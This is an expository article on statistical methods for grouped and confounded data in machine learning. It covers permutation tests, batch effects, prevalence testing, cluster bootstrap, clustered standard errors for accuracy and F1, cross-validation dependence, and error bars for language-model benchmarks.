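Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, simulated what happens as batches and labels become more closely aligned. They randomly assigned samples from a clinical trial's gene expression data to two classes and divided the training samples into two batches. They then altered the expression values of many genes in one batch, as a different laboratory or date might. In one set of simulations, the classes had no real differences.

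On new data without the batch effect, the classifiers were wrong about 50% of the time, as expected. Cross-validation also estimated an error of about 50% when each batch had the same mixture of classes. The estimate fell as batch and class became more closely aligned, reaching 0% when each class had its own batch.

A free shuffle would make that perfect score look highly significant, because random labels almost never line up exactly with the batches. With one class per batch, shuffling within batches never changes the labels, so p is always 1.

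Researchers often try to remove batch effects before training. Soneson and colleagues used ComBat, a common method that adjusts each gene's average and spread in each batch. When the classes had no real differences and were partially aligned with the batches, the correction didn't remove the bias. ComBat used the class labels to preserve differences between the classes, and it also preserved some of the batch effect.

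When the batches aligned completely with the classes, ComBat correction made cross-validation far too pessimistic. It gave every gene the same average in both batches, and therefore in both classes. If a gene happened to be higher in class 2 in the training folds, it had to be lower in class 2 in the test fold, so the classifier tended to predict the wrong class.

The correction improved the classifiers and left negligible bias when the classes really differed and the alignment was mild. In a permutation test, an analyst should repeat the correction for every shuffle, just like the tuning.

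*Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* describes a real failure of this sort. The researchers used RNA from blood platelets to look for breast cancer, but the hospital of origin clearly affected the data, and they couldn't correct for it without losing performance. On 37 new patients and 36 controls from one hospital, their two classifiers had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.54, close to chance.

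### Two waves of recruitment

The audit by Datta and Miranda Soberanis includes a dataset where disease and batch overlap but can still be partly separated. It has one blood sample from each of 40 people with Parkinson's and 19 controls, and 22,277 gene activity measurements per sample.

The dataset doesn't record batches, but the raw file names contain an enrolment code. Some codes cover both patients and controls, with 18 of each in total. The other codes cover only one class each, with 22 patients and one control in total. Datta and Miranda Soberanis treated the two sets of codes as two waves of recruitment.

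Gene expression predicted a person's wave with an AUC of 0.855. This alone doesn't show a batch effect, because nearly everyone in the second wave had Parkinson's, so a model could predict the wave by detecting the disease. When the test was repeated with only the 40 patients, who all have the same diagnosis, the AUC was 0.906.

They shuffled the wave labels among these patients 100 times. They compared a score of 0.882 with the shuffled scores, which averaged 0.515. The p-value was 0.010, the lowest that 100 shuffles allow. The two waves of patients therefore differ in some way that shows up in the blood data.

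Datta and Miranda Soberanis call this difference non-biological, but the test doesn't establish that, because the patients in one wave may have been older or more severely ill. The waves are also a guess based on file names.

Among the 36 people from the balanced wave, the AUC for diagnosis was 0.838, compared with 0.844 in the full dataset, so the difference between waves can't fully explain the diagnostic result. With so few people, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from 0.626 to 1.

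The audit doesn't report a permutation test of diagnosis within waves, but this dataset is large enough for one. The balanced wave has 36 people, and there are about 9 billion ways to choose which 18 are labelled as patients. If the enrolment codes mark matched pairs of one patient and one control, the test should swap labels only within pairs, which still allows 2¹⁸ = 262,144 relabellings.

### Labels that change within a person

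In activity recognition with phones, the same person contributes records labelled "walking" and "sitting". Chaibub Neto and colleagues note that their subject-level test doesn't directly apply to such data. They suggest restricted permutations as a possible solution but leave the details to future work.

Hurlbert's rule is a reasonable starting point. An activity belongs to a stretch of time, so the analyst should shuffle stretches within each person. Shuffling single records would usually be wrong, because someone who walks for 30 seconds produces about a dozen 2.56-second records, and these resemble each other more than records from two separate walks do.

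Brain scanning data have the same structure, since each person sees several kinds of picture. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, reanalysed scans of 12 people who had each completed five scanning runs. For a comparison of two kinds of picture, they either swapped the two labels throughout a run or left them alone. Five runs allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns, but each gives the same accuracy as the pattern that swaps exactly the other runs, so only 16 are distinct.

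With 16 patterns, no single person's p-value could be below 1/16, or about 0.06. Across 12 people there are 16¹², or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, combinations, because each person can have any of the 16 patterns.

Johannes Stelzer and colleagues proposed a widely used way to combine them in 2013. In later lecture slides, Stelzer (2015), in *Statistical inference and multiple testing correction in MVPA*, framed the problem as how likely a given accuracy would be if the classifier were guessing. (MVPA, or multivariate pattern analysis, means decoding from patterns across many measurements.) The test works as follows:

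1. Train and test a separate classifier on each person's own records, and average the accuracies.
2. Shuffle the labels within each person many times, repeating the training and testing each time.
3. Draw one shuffled accuracy at random for each person, and average them. Repeat this many times to get the null distribution.

Etzel's *demo* (2015) provides code for a group-level test with classifiers trained within each person. In simulations, *Cross validation and permutations in MVPA* (2021) found that repeating the full cross-validation, as in step 2, was the only valid way to permute.

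### Does the result apply to other people?

Allefeld and colleagues argue that neither Stelzer's test nor an ordinary t-test on the accuracies can show that an effect is typical of people in general, though researchers often interpret a significant group result that way.

They argue that a person's true accuracy can't be below chance. A measured accuracy may be 45% by bad luck, but brain signals can't contain less than no information about the picture. So if the average true accuracy in the population is 50%, everyone's must be exactly 50%. The null hypothesis that the average is at chance is then the same as the hypothesis that nobody has the effect, and rejecting it shows only that somebody does.

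Their simulations support this. The t-test on accuracies became more likely to give a significant result as people's responses differed more from each other, even though the average response was zero. A significant result could also be highly likely when only a small minority of people had any effect.

One objection is that decoding studies sometimes find accuracies that seem reliably below chance. Allefeld and colleagues attribute these to faults such as systematic changes between scanning runs, which break the assumptions of cross-validation. This reply seems fair, since the accuracy then no longer measures information.

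The effect can also go in opposite directions in different people. Gilron, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2016), in *What's in a pattern?*, give the example of a brain area where half of the people respond more to one condition and half respond less. A separate classifier for each person works well, even though the people share no pattern. In scans of 20 people listening to voices and other sounds, a test for any pattern, shared or not, and a test for a shared pattern found brain regions that only partly overlapped.

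A researcher can check whether people share a pattern by training a model on some people and testing it on others, but within-person shuffling is still the wrong test of the result. Suppose 12 people each provide 100 records, and every person's signal clearly distinguishes two conditions. The signal rises from the first condition to the second in eight people and falls in four. A model trained on 11 people and tested on the twelfth learns that the signal usually rises. Across all 12 people, this prediction is right for the eight and wrong for the four, for an accuracy of 67%.

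If we shuffle labels within people, accuracy on the shuffled labels will rarely be more than a few points from 50%, so p will be close to zero. This correctly shows that these people respond to the conditions, but it isn't good evidence that most other people respond in the same direction. If each person's signal were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would still occur in 39% of studies.

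The appropriate shuffle either swaps the two labels on all of a person's records or leaves them all unchanged. With 12 people, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible shuffles, and this test gives p = 0.39. Winkler and colleagues describe a closely related method that reverses the sign of all the values in a block together. Both methods assume that under the null hypothesis, each person's difference is equally likely to go in either direction. With more than two labels, an analyst can randomly rename them for each person, as *Same Evidence, Different Target* did for groups of scenarios.

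This approach doesn't work with a separate classifier for each person, because swapping all of someone's labels leaves their accuracy unchanged. It can also miss real effects, because brains differ in their fine structure and a region may carry the same information in everyone but in different patterns.

### How many people have the effect?

Allefeld and colleagues recommend testing the effect's *prevalence*, the share of the population that has it. Their method starts with the lowest accuracy among the N people tested. Let q be the probability that one person with no effect would reach that accuracy by luck. The p-value for the hypothesis that nobody has the effect is qᴺ. For the hypothesis that at most a share γ of people have it, the p-value is

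p = [(1 − γ) × q + γ]ᴺ

The formula is conservative because it assumes that everyone with the effect is certain to reach the lowest accuracy. With 12 people and q = 0.2, the first p-value is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The second, for a share of one half, is 0.6¹², or about 0.002, so we can conclude that most people have the effect.

The number of people, N, limits how strong a claim this method can support. Even if q is zero, the highest share that can be ruled out at the 5% level is 0.05 to the power 1/N. That is 0.47 for four people, so showing that a majority have the effect requires at least five. For 12 people it is 0.78, but in the scans that Allefeld and colleagues analysed, the limited number of permutations lowered it to 0.70. About half of the locations where they could show that at least one person had the effect reached this limit.

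A simpler method is to test each person separately and count the significant results. *Imaging of neural oscillations with embedded inferential and group prevalence statistics* does this with a binomial test. If individual tests have a 5% false positive rate and never miss a real effect, three significant people out of 12 are enough to show that somebody has the effect. Ten are needed to show that most people have it.

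*Bayesian inference of population prevalence* uses the same counts to estimate how common an effect is, with a range of plausible values. Researchers have since applied prevalence testing to small groups of intensively scanned people, for example in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*.

There is still no agreed method. *An introduction to time-resolved decoding analysis for M/EEG* (2019) describes several group tests and advises choosing one based on the experimental question. Allefeld and colleagues also accept that testing whether anyone has the effect is legitimate. They object only to describing the result as typical, and that objection seems right. It doesn't apply to diagnostic models, which classify people instead of decoding each person's own records.

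### Starting from the claim

Writing down the claim to be tested removes much of the conflict between the rules for choosing a level. For claims about new people, the table assumes that the test set contains only people who were absent from the training data.

| Claim | What to shuffle |
|---|---|
| Patients' data differ from controls' data, for whatever reason | Diagnoses among all people |
| They differ among people from the same site or batch | Diagnoses among people within each site or batch |
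| A practice adopted by whole hospitals affects the data | Labels among hospitals |
| The signals of at least some people reflect the activity or picture | Labels of runs or stretches, within each person |
| People share a pattern that a model can use on new people | Both labels swapped, or not, for each whole person |
| Most people have the effect | Labels within each person, followed by a test of prevalence |

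A researcher can then choose the shuffle in four steps:

1. Find the unit to which the label belongs, and keep all of its records together.
2. List what else differs between units with different labels, such as site, batch, date or age. Where the claim excludes one of these as an explanation, shuffle only among units that match on it.
3. Count the distinct relabellings before training any models. If there are too few for a significant result, recruit more people where the labels are mixed, or make a weaker claim.
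4. Choose the shuffle before seeing the results, and report any others as checks on the explanation.

Under step 3, the researchers in the unbalanced 12-subject study can't claim that the model detects disease rather than site. They could still report the free shuffle if they say that site might explain the result.

No shuffle can separate the effect of disease from the effect of batch if every patient was in one batch and every control in another. Shuffling also can't help when each class comes from only one site or bacterial strain and the claim is about sites or strains in general.

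An unrecorded confounder is just as hard to handle, because the analyst doesn't know which units match on it. The US National Institute of Mental Health teaches that a permutation test corrects for a confounder only if the analyst has modelled it accurately.

A shuffle also can't show how well a model will work at a hospital that wasn't in the study. Measuring that requires data from other hospitals. For the same reason, *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* recommends testing on new batches instead of merging the batches and splitting them at random.

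## What can be concluded from few groups, and how should uncertainty be reported?

When a study has too few subjects for a useful permutation test, recording the same subjects more often doesn't help, because the number of relabellings stays the same. Analysts can instead average each subject's records, fit a mixed model, or combine shuffling with resampling. All three can give a p-value below 0.05 with only six subjects, but they need stronger assumptions than a permutation test.

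### More records or more people

Suppose a model classifies 70% of records correctly, and we want to show that its accuracy is above 60%. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give a formula for the number of test records this takes. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, it is

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × V / (0.70 − 0.60)²

Here V is the variance of a single record, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, multiplied by the design effect. Dividing N by m, the number of records per person, gives

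people needed = 130 × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

where ρ is the intraclass correlation of the model's successes. Extra records reduce only the second term in the brackets, so the number of people can't fall below 130ρ.

| Records per person | People needed, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 10 | 25 | 72 | 119 |
| 100 | 15 | 66 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 65 | 117 |

The same formula shows what happens to a study that can't reach these numbers. With 20 people, ten records each and ρ = 0.5, the power is about 37%. Collecting a thousand records from each person raises it to 40%, while recruiting 20 more people raises it to 59%. (The formula relies on large samples, so the smallest numbers in the table are optimistic.)

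### One value per subject

The simplest way to analyse grouped data is to average each subject's records and compare the averages. In *Analyzing nested experimental designs*, Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated an experiment with four treated mice and four controls, each tested 500 times. A t-test on the eight averages gave p = 0.038, and a more elaborate method that used every trial gave p = 0.037. The results were similar because an average of 500 trials is so precise that nearly all the remaining variation is between mice.

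*Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* objects that reducing several hundred data points to a single mean loses a lot of information. This objection seems weak for a comparison of averages, since the loss is smallest when each subject has hundreds of records. The objection matters more if the number of records varies widely, because an average of three records then counts as much as an average of 300.

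An analyst can combine a classifier's outputs into one prediction per person, as the autism study did. In that study, 30 of the 40 predictions were correct, which gives a Wilson interval (a standard interval for proportions) of 60% to 86%. This interval is only a rough guide, because the cross-validated models that made the predictions shared most of their training data.

A t-test can give a small p-value with three subjects per class because it assumes that the averages are normally distributed, but six values are too few to check this. In simulations by Kulkarni and colleagues, the ordinary t-test reliably kept its false positive rate at 5% only when the data were normal. With a further level of nesting, it became too conservative, which makes real effects harder to detect.

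### Mixed models with few clusters

A mixed model keeps all the records and estimates how much subjects vary around the average for their class. Most studies that use mixed models have more than 20 clusters, according to Kulkarni and colleagues, while biomedical experiments most often have three to five. Earlier simulations found that with so few clusters the false positive rate can be too high or too low, depending on whether the effect is between or within clusters.

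In their simulations, a mixed model gave too many false positives for an effect between clusters. They blame *shrinkage*, which pulls each cluster's estimated average towards the overall average. Shrinkage probably isn't the main cause, because it doesn't change the estimated difference between treatments when every cluster has the same number of records.

A likelier cause is that many programs compare the result with a normal distribution, which assumes that the variation between clusters is known exactly. When three clusters are compared with three others, the correct distribution is a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. Using the normal distribution instead raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 12%. Small-sample corrections can fix this, but in this simple design the corrected model gives essentially the same p-value as a t-test on the six cluster averages. Mixed models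 are more useful when subjects have different numbers of records or the data have several levels.

### Combining shuffling with resampling

Kulkarni and colleagues propose *hierarchical resampling*, which they provide in a Python package called Hierarch. It combines a permutation test with the *bootstrap*, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new datasets from the observed one. In their example, three wells of cells receive a treatment and three don't, and each well has three images:

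1. Average the images in each well, and compute the t statistic for treated against untreated wells.
2. For each well, draw three images at random from its own three, allowing repeats, and average them.
3. Compute the t statistic for all 20 ways to label three of the six wells "treated".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. With 500 repetitions, this gives 10,000 values.
5. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as extreme as the one from step 1.

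An ordinary permutation test of the six averages can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/20, or 0.1. Hierarchical resampling gave 0.0429.

The p-value is lower here because the real labelling and its mirror image, which always count towards it in the ordinary test, count only when the redrawn images give a t statistic at least as extreme as the original. This adds no information about how wells differ. If the real labelling and its mirror image count in 43% of the draws and no other labelling ever gives a t statistic that extreme, the p-value is 0.43 × 0.1 = 0.043. Another example in the paper has only eight permutations, so the ordinary minimum is 0.25, and the reported p-value is 0.118, again a little under half the minimum.

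This also suggests why the method can have about the right false positive rate. If the treatment does nothing, the real labelling will still be one of the two most extreme in 10% of experiments. If about half of those get a p-value below 0.05, the false positive rate is about 5%. But the proof behind permutation tests doesn't cover this step, so the evidence for the method with six clusters comes from simulations.

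Kulkarni and colleagues simulated 10,206 datasets for each setting, with both normal and very skewed data. The false positive rate stayed close to 5% with eight clusters, but with six it was too high for some distributions when records varied much more between clusters than within them. Diagnostic datasets often have this pattern, so I would not rely on the method for a study of six patients.

The method also assumes that a subject's records are a random sample of those the researchers could have taken. That is true of a few microscope fields chosen at random from a well, but not of overlapping windows cut from one recording. Kulkarni and colleagues tested the method on differences between averages, not on classifier scores, and retraining a classifier 10,000 times would often be impractical. For the five *Staphylococcus aureus* isolates, the method might give a p-value below 0.1, but the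 evidence would still come from two resistant and three susceptible isolates.

They regard at least five subjects per treatment as the most robust solution. With five subjects in each of two groups, there are 252 possible labellings, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value in a permutation test is 0.008.

Another of their examples shows how the conclusion depends on the number of groups at each level. Three mice each supply six cultures of neurons, and three of the six cultures from each mouse receive a drug. Shuffling labels within each mouse allows 20³ = 8,000 relabellings and gives a p-value of 0.027. This analysis assumes that the drug has the same effect in every mouse. Allowing the effect to differ between mice leaves 2³ = 8 relabellings and gives the p-value of 0.118 mentioned above. The experiment can show that the drug affects neurons from these three mice, but it provides little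 evidence about the average effect in other mice.

### The cluster bootstrap

An interval is often more useful than a p-value, because it shows which levels of performance are compatible with the data. The *cluster bootstrap* gives one for almost any score, including the AUC. For a trained model and a test set of n subjects, it works as follows:

1. Draw n subjects at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and take all of each subject's records. A subject drawn twice counts twice.
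2. Compute the score on the resulting dataset.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a few thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores as the ends of a 95% interval.

*ClusterBootstrap*, an R package that applies this idea to regression models, also offers intervals that correct for bias and skew. Its developers stress that the resampling should mirror how the data were collected. For example, if a study recruited 20 patients and 20 controls separately, each resample should include 20 of each.

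The foraging study resampled at several levels, drawing animals, then sessions from each animal, then patches of food from each session. To estimate the uncertainty of an average, resampling only whole animals is usually enough. Each animal's average already includes the noise from its sessions and patches, so resampling these as well counts that noise twice.

Percentile intervals made by resampling subjects are too narrow when there are few subjects. If subjects' averages are normally distributed, the interval is about 37% narrower than the correct t interval with five subjects, and about 9% narrower with 20. This fits Alve's simulations, where resampling subjects gave too many false positives.

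### Intervals for accuracy and F1

Hong and colleagues calculate the interval directly, without resampling. Their method treats the trained model as fixed and the test subjects as independent, and it allows any pattern of dependence within a subject. For accuracy, let cᵢ be the number of subject i's mᵢ records that the model classified correctly, and N the total number of records. Then

standard error = √[ Σ (cᵢ − mᵢ × accuracy)² ] / N

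Suppose four people have ten records each, and the model gets 10, 9, 8 and 5 of them right. The accuracy is 80%, or an average of 8 correct per person. The differences from that average are 2, 1, 0 and −3, their squares add up to 14, and the standard error is √14/40, or 0.094. The ordinary formula for 40 independent records gives 0.063.

The *F1 score* measures how well a model finds positive cases without raising false alarms. With TP, FP and FN as the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

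F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

standard error = √[ Σ (2TPᵢ − F1 × (2TPᵢ + FPᵢ + FNᵢ))² ] / (2TP + FP + FN)

Both standard errors are special cases of one formula. Let p be the shares of records in each cell of the confusion matrix, the table of predicted against true labels, and let Sᵢ be subject i's counts in those cells. For any score g(p) that changes smoothly with p,

Uᵢ = Sᵢ − mᵢp

Ω = (1/N) Σ UᵢUᵢᵀ

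standard error = √[ ∇g(p)ᵀ Ω ∇g(p) / N ]

Ω records how much the counts vary between subjects, and the gradient ∇g converts that into variation in the score.

Hong and colleagues tested the intervals on 2,000 simulated datasets per setting, with 100 to 300 records per subject. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true value when a subject's records were strongly and equally correlated. "Ordinary" intervals treat all records as independent.

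| Test subjects | Positive records | Accuracy, clustered | Accuracy, ordinary | F1, clustered | F1, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 92.6% | 21.7% | 92.5% | 17.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 94.2% | 19.6% | 94.2% | 17.1% |
| 200 | 50% | 94.7% | 24.1% | 94.0% | 18.6% |
| 25 | 20% | 91.6% | 27.4% | 85.7% | 24.3% |
| 50 | 20% | 93.3% | 27.0% | 91.9% | 24.7% |
| 200 | 20% | 93.8% | 26.9% | 94.4% | 24.9% |

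The ordinary intervals get narrower as subjects are added, but they are still too narrow for the actual precision of the estimates. The clustered intervals work well with about 50 or more subjects, but with 25 subjects and few positive records, the clustered interval for F1 misses the true value about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

The formula also fails when the model classifies every record correctly, because all the differences are then zero and so is the standard error, even with only three subjects. It doesn't cover scores from cross-validation or the AUC, which isn't a function of a single confusion matrix.

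Hong and colleagues applied the method to the 30-person smartphone activity data that Saeb and colleagues had used. They trained a small random forest on two people and tested it on 25 others. Its F1, averaged over the activities, was 0.774, and they asked whether this exceeded a benchmark of 0.755. The standard error was 0.004 (p < 0.001) when they treated the records as independent, and 0.020 (p = 0.181, 95% interval 0.734 to 0.814) when they accounted for which records came from the same person.

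The example also shows that planning a study from a tiny pilot is risky. Data from the remaining three people had suggested that 23 test subjects would give 90% power. The standard error from the 25 test subjects implies a variance more than three times the pilot estimate, and at that variance 90% power would have required roughly 80 people.

### Dependence between folds

Cross-validation creates another kind of dependence, even when every record comes from a different person. Suppose an analyst compares two models with 10-fold cross-validation and gets ten differences in score. Any two training sets share eight-ninths of their records, so the differences are correlated, but a paired t-test treats them as independent.

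If each pair of differences has correlation r, the true variance of the average of J differences exceeds the t-test's estimate by a factor of

[1 + (J − 1)r] / (1 − r)

The numerator is the design effect, with the folds as members of a single group. For r = 0.1, the factor is about 2 with ten folds. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times gives 300 differences and a factor of about 34. (Repeated cross-validation really has more than one correlation, so this is a simplification.)

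Zeng, Li and colleagues searched high-impact journals for papers from June 2020 to June 2025 and found 1,875 that compared models (*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, May 2026). More than half did not clearly report a test or an interval. Of the 210 that clearly applied a test to cross-validation results, 204 (97%) used one that wrongly assumes the folds are independent.

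To measure how repeating cross-validation affects false positives, they took datasets of images, brain scans, forest cover and metabolic networks, and made two copies of each sample. They independently shuffled the same share of labels in each copy and trained the same algorithm on both, so the two models had equal expected performance. Over 420 scenarios, the paired t-test and the similar Wilcoxon test found a significant difference about 19% of the time with one round of 10-fold cross-validation, and 77% of the time with 30 rounds. The rate approaches 100% with further repetition, because two models almost always differ slightly on any particular dataset, and the tests count every repetition as new evidence.

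Zeng and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean 97% of the findings are false, since a large difference can still be significant under a correct test. The permutation tests for a classifier described earlier are also unaffected when they repeat the full cross-validation for every relabelling, because the shuffled scores then have the same dependence between folds. However, they test whether the data contain any signal, not whether one model beats another.

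### The SHARP test

The correlation r between folds can't be estimated from a single round of cross-validation, because the spread of the differences estimates σ²(1 − r), where σ² is their true variance, and many combinations of σ² and r give the same value. The *corrected resampled t-test*, from 2003, assumes that r equals the share of data in each test fold. In the simulations, its false positive rate was clearly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with five folds and 44% of those with ten, though it did well in a second set of simulations.

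Zeng and colleagues propose the *SHARP* (Split-HAlf RePeated) test, which estimates both quantities:

1. Divide the dataset at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Cross-validate both models within each half, and average the difference in score over the folds. This gives one difference for A and one for B.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with new random halves, for example 60 times with five folds.
4. Estimate the variance and correlation of these differences, and use them to test whether the overall average is zero.

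The two halves share no records, so their results within one repetition are independent. The difference between them therefore shows the true variance, and comparing this with the spread across repetitions shows the correlation. SHARP kept false positives near or below 5% in nearly all scenarios, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference about 96% of the time. Its power was 27.8 percentage points higher than that of the 5×2 t-test, an older test that also controls false positives. However, SHARP compares models trained on less than half of the data, and the better model at that size may not be the better one when trained on all of it.

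SHARP as published doesn't handle grouped records, because it divides the dataset by record. If one person's recordings end up in both halves, the halves are no longer independent, and the test will underestimate the variance. Keeping each person's recordings together when assigning them to halves, and then to folds, should fix this, since the derivation only needs independent halves. Zeng and colleagues didn't test that version. It would also make the training sets very small when there are few people, as 20 subjects would leave ten in each half and eight in each training set.

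### What to report

Zeng and colleagues ask researchers to report the number of folds and repetitions, the exact test, and how many values went into it. With ten folds repeated 30 times, the test could use 300 fold scores or 30 averages, and a reader can't judge the p-value without knowing which.

A paper on grouped data should report the number of subjects in each class beside the score. "F1 of 0.774, 95% interval 0.734 to 0.814, from 25 people" is more informative than the same score with a count of several thousand records. The paper should also name the unit that the analyst kept together when splitting, shuffling or resampling. With fewer than about ten subjects, no interval is very trustworthy, and printing each subject's result is better because it shows whether one or two people account for the score.

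### Questions that share a passage

In language-model benchmarks, questions about the same passage form a group. When the metric is accuracy, the clustered standard error from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (November 2024) is practically the same as the one from Hong and colleagues, with passages instead of people as the groups.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approach on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the reason that averages of many values are roughly normally distributed.) Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When questions came in clusters, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals contained it less than 95% of the time on small benchmarks.

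Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model in which each passage has its own difficulty, and it did better in their simulations. Bayesian intervals have an advantage when the simulated accuracies come from the distribution the model assumes, though the simulations also included other distributions.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares Miller's formula with a mixed model that gives each passage a random offset. The two agree if questions are equally correlated within every passage. If some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the mixed model uses a single average correlation for all passages. In a comparison of two language models, any offset that affects both equally cancels out, leaving only the extent to which a passage is easier for one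 model than the other.

Other researchers have applied the same methods to new kinds of groups. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides a cluster bootstrap for questions that share a passage and for repeated answers to one question. *LUCID* (2026) studies the separate steps in a model's reasoning, where steps from one problem share errors. It clusters standard errors by problem and keeps all steps from a problem in the same fold.

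Groups can also cross rather than nest. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), language models answered 116 survey questions while given up to 2,700 invented biographies, so each answer shares a question with some answers and a biography with others. The researchers recalculated their standard errors to account for both kinds of grouping. The large effects, such as the effect of a biography's political ideology, remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not. The method from Hong and colleagues can't handle crossed groups like these.

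If a claim is about language models in general, each model counts as one group, however many questions it answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 groups. It puts the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8 to 12% for panels of 11 to 20 models.
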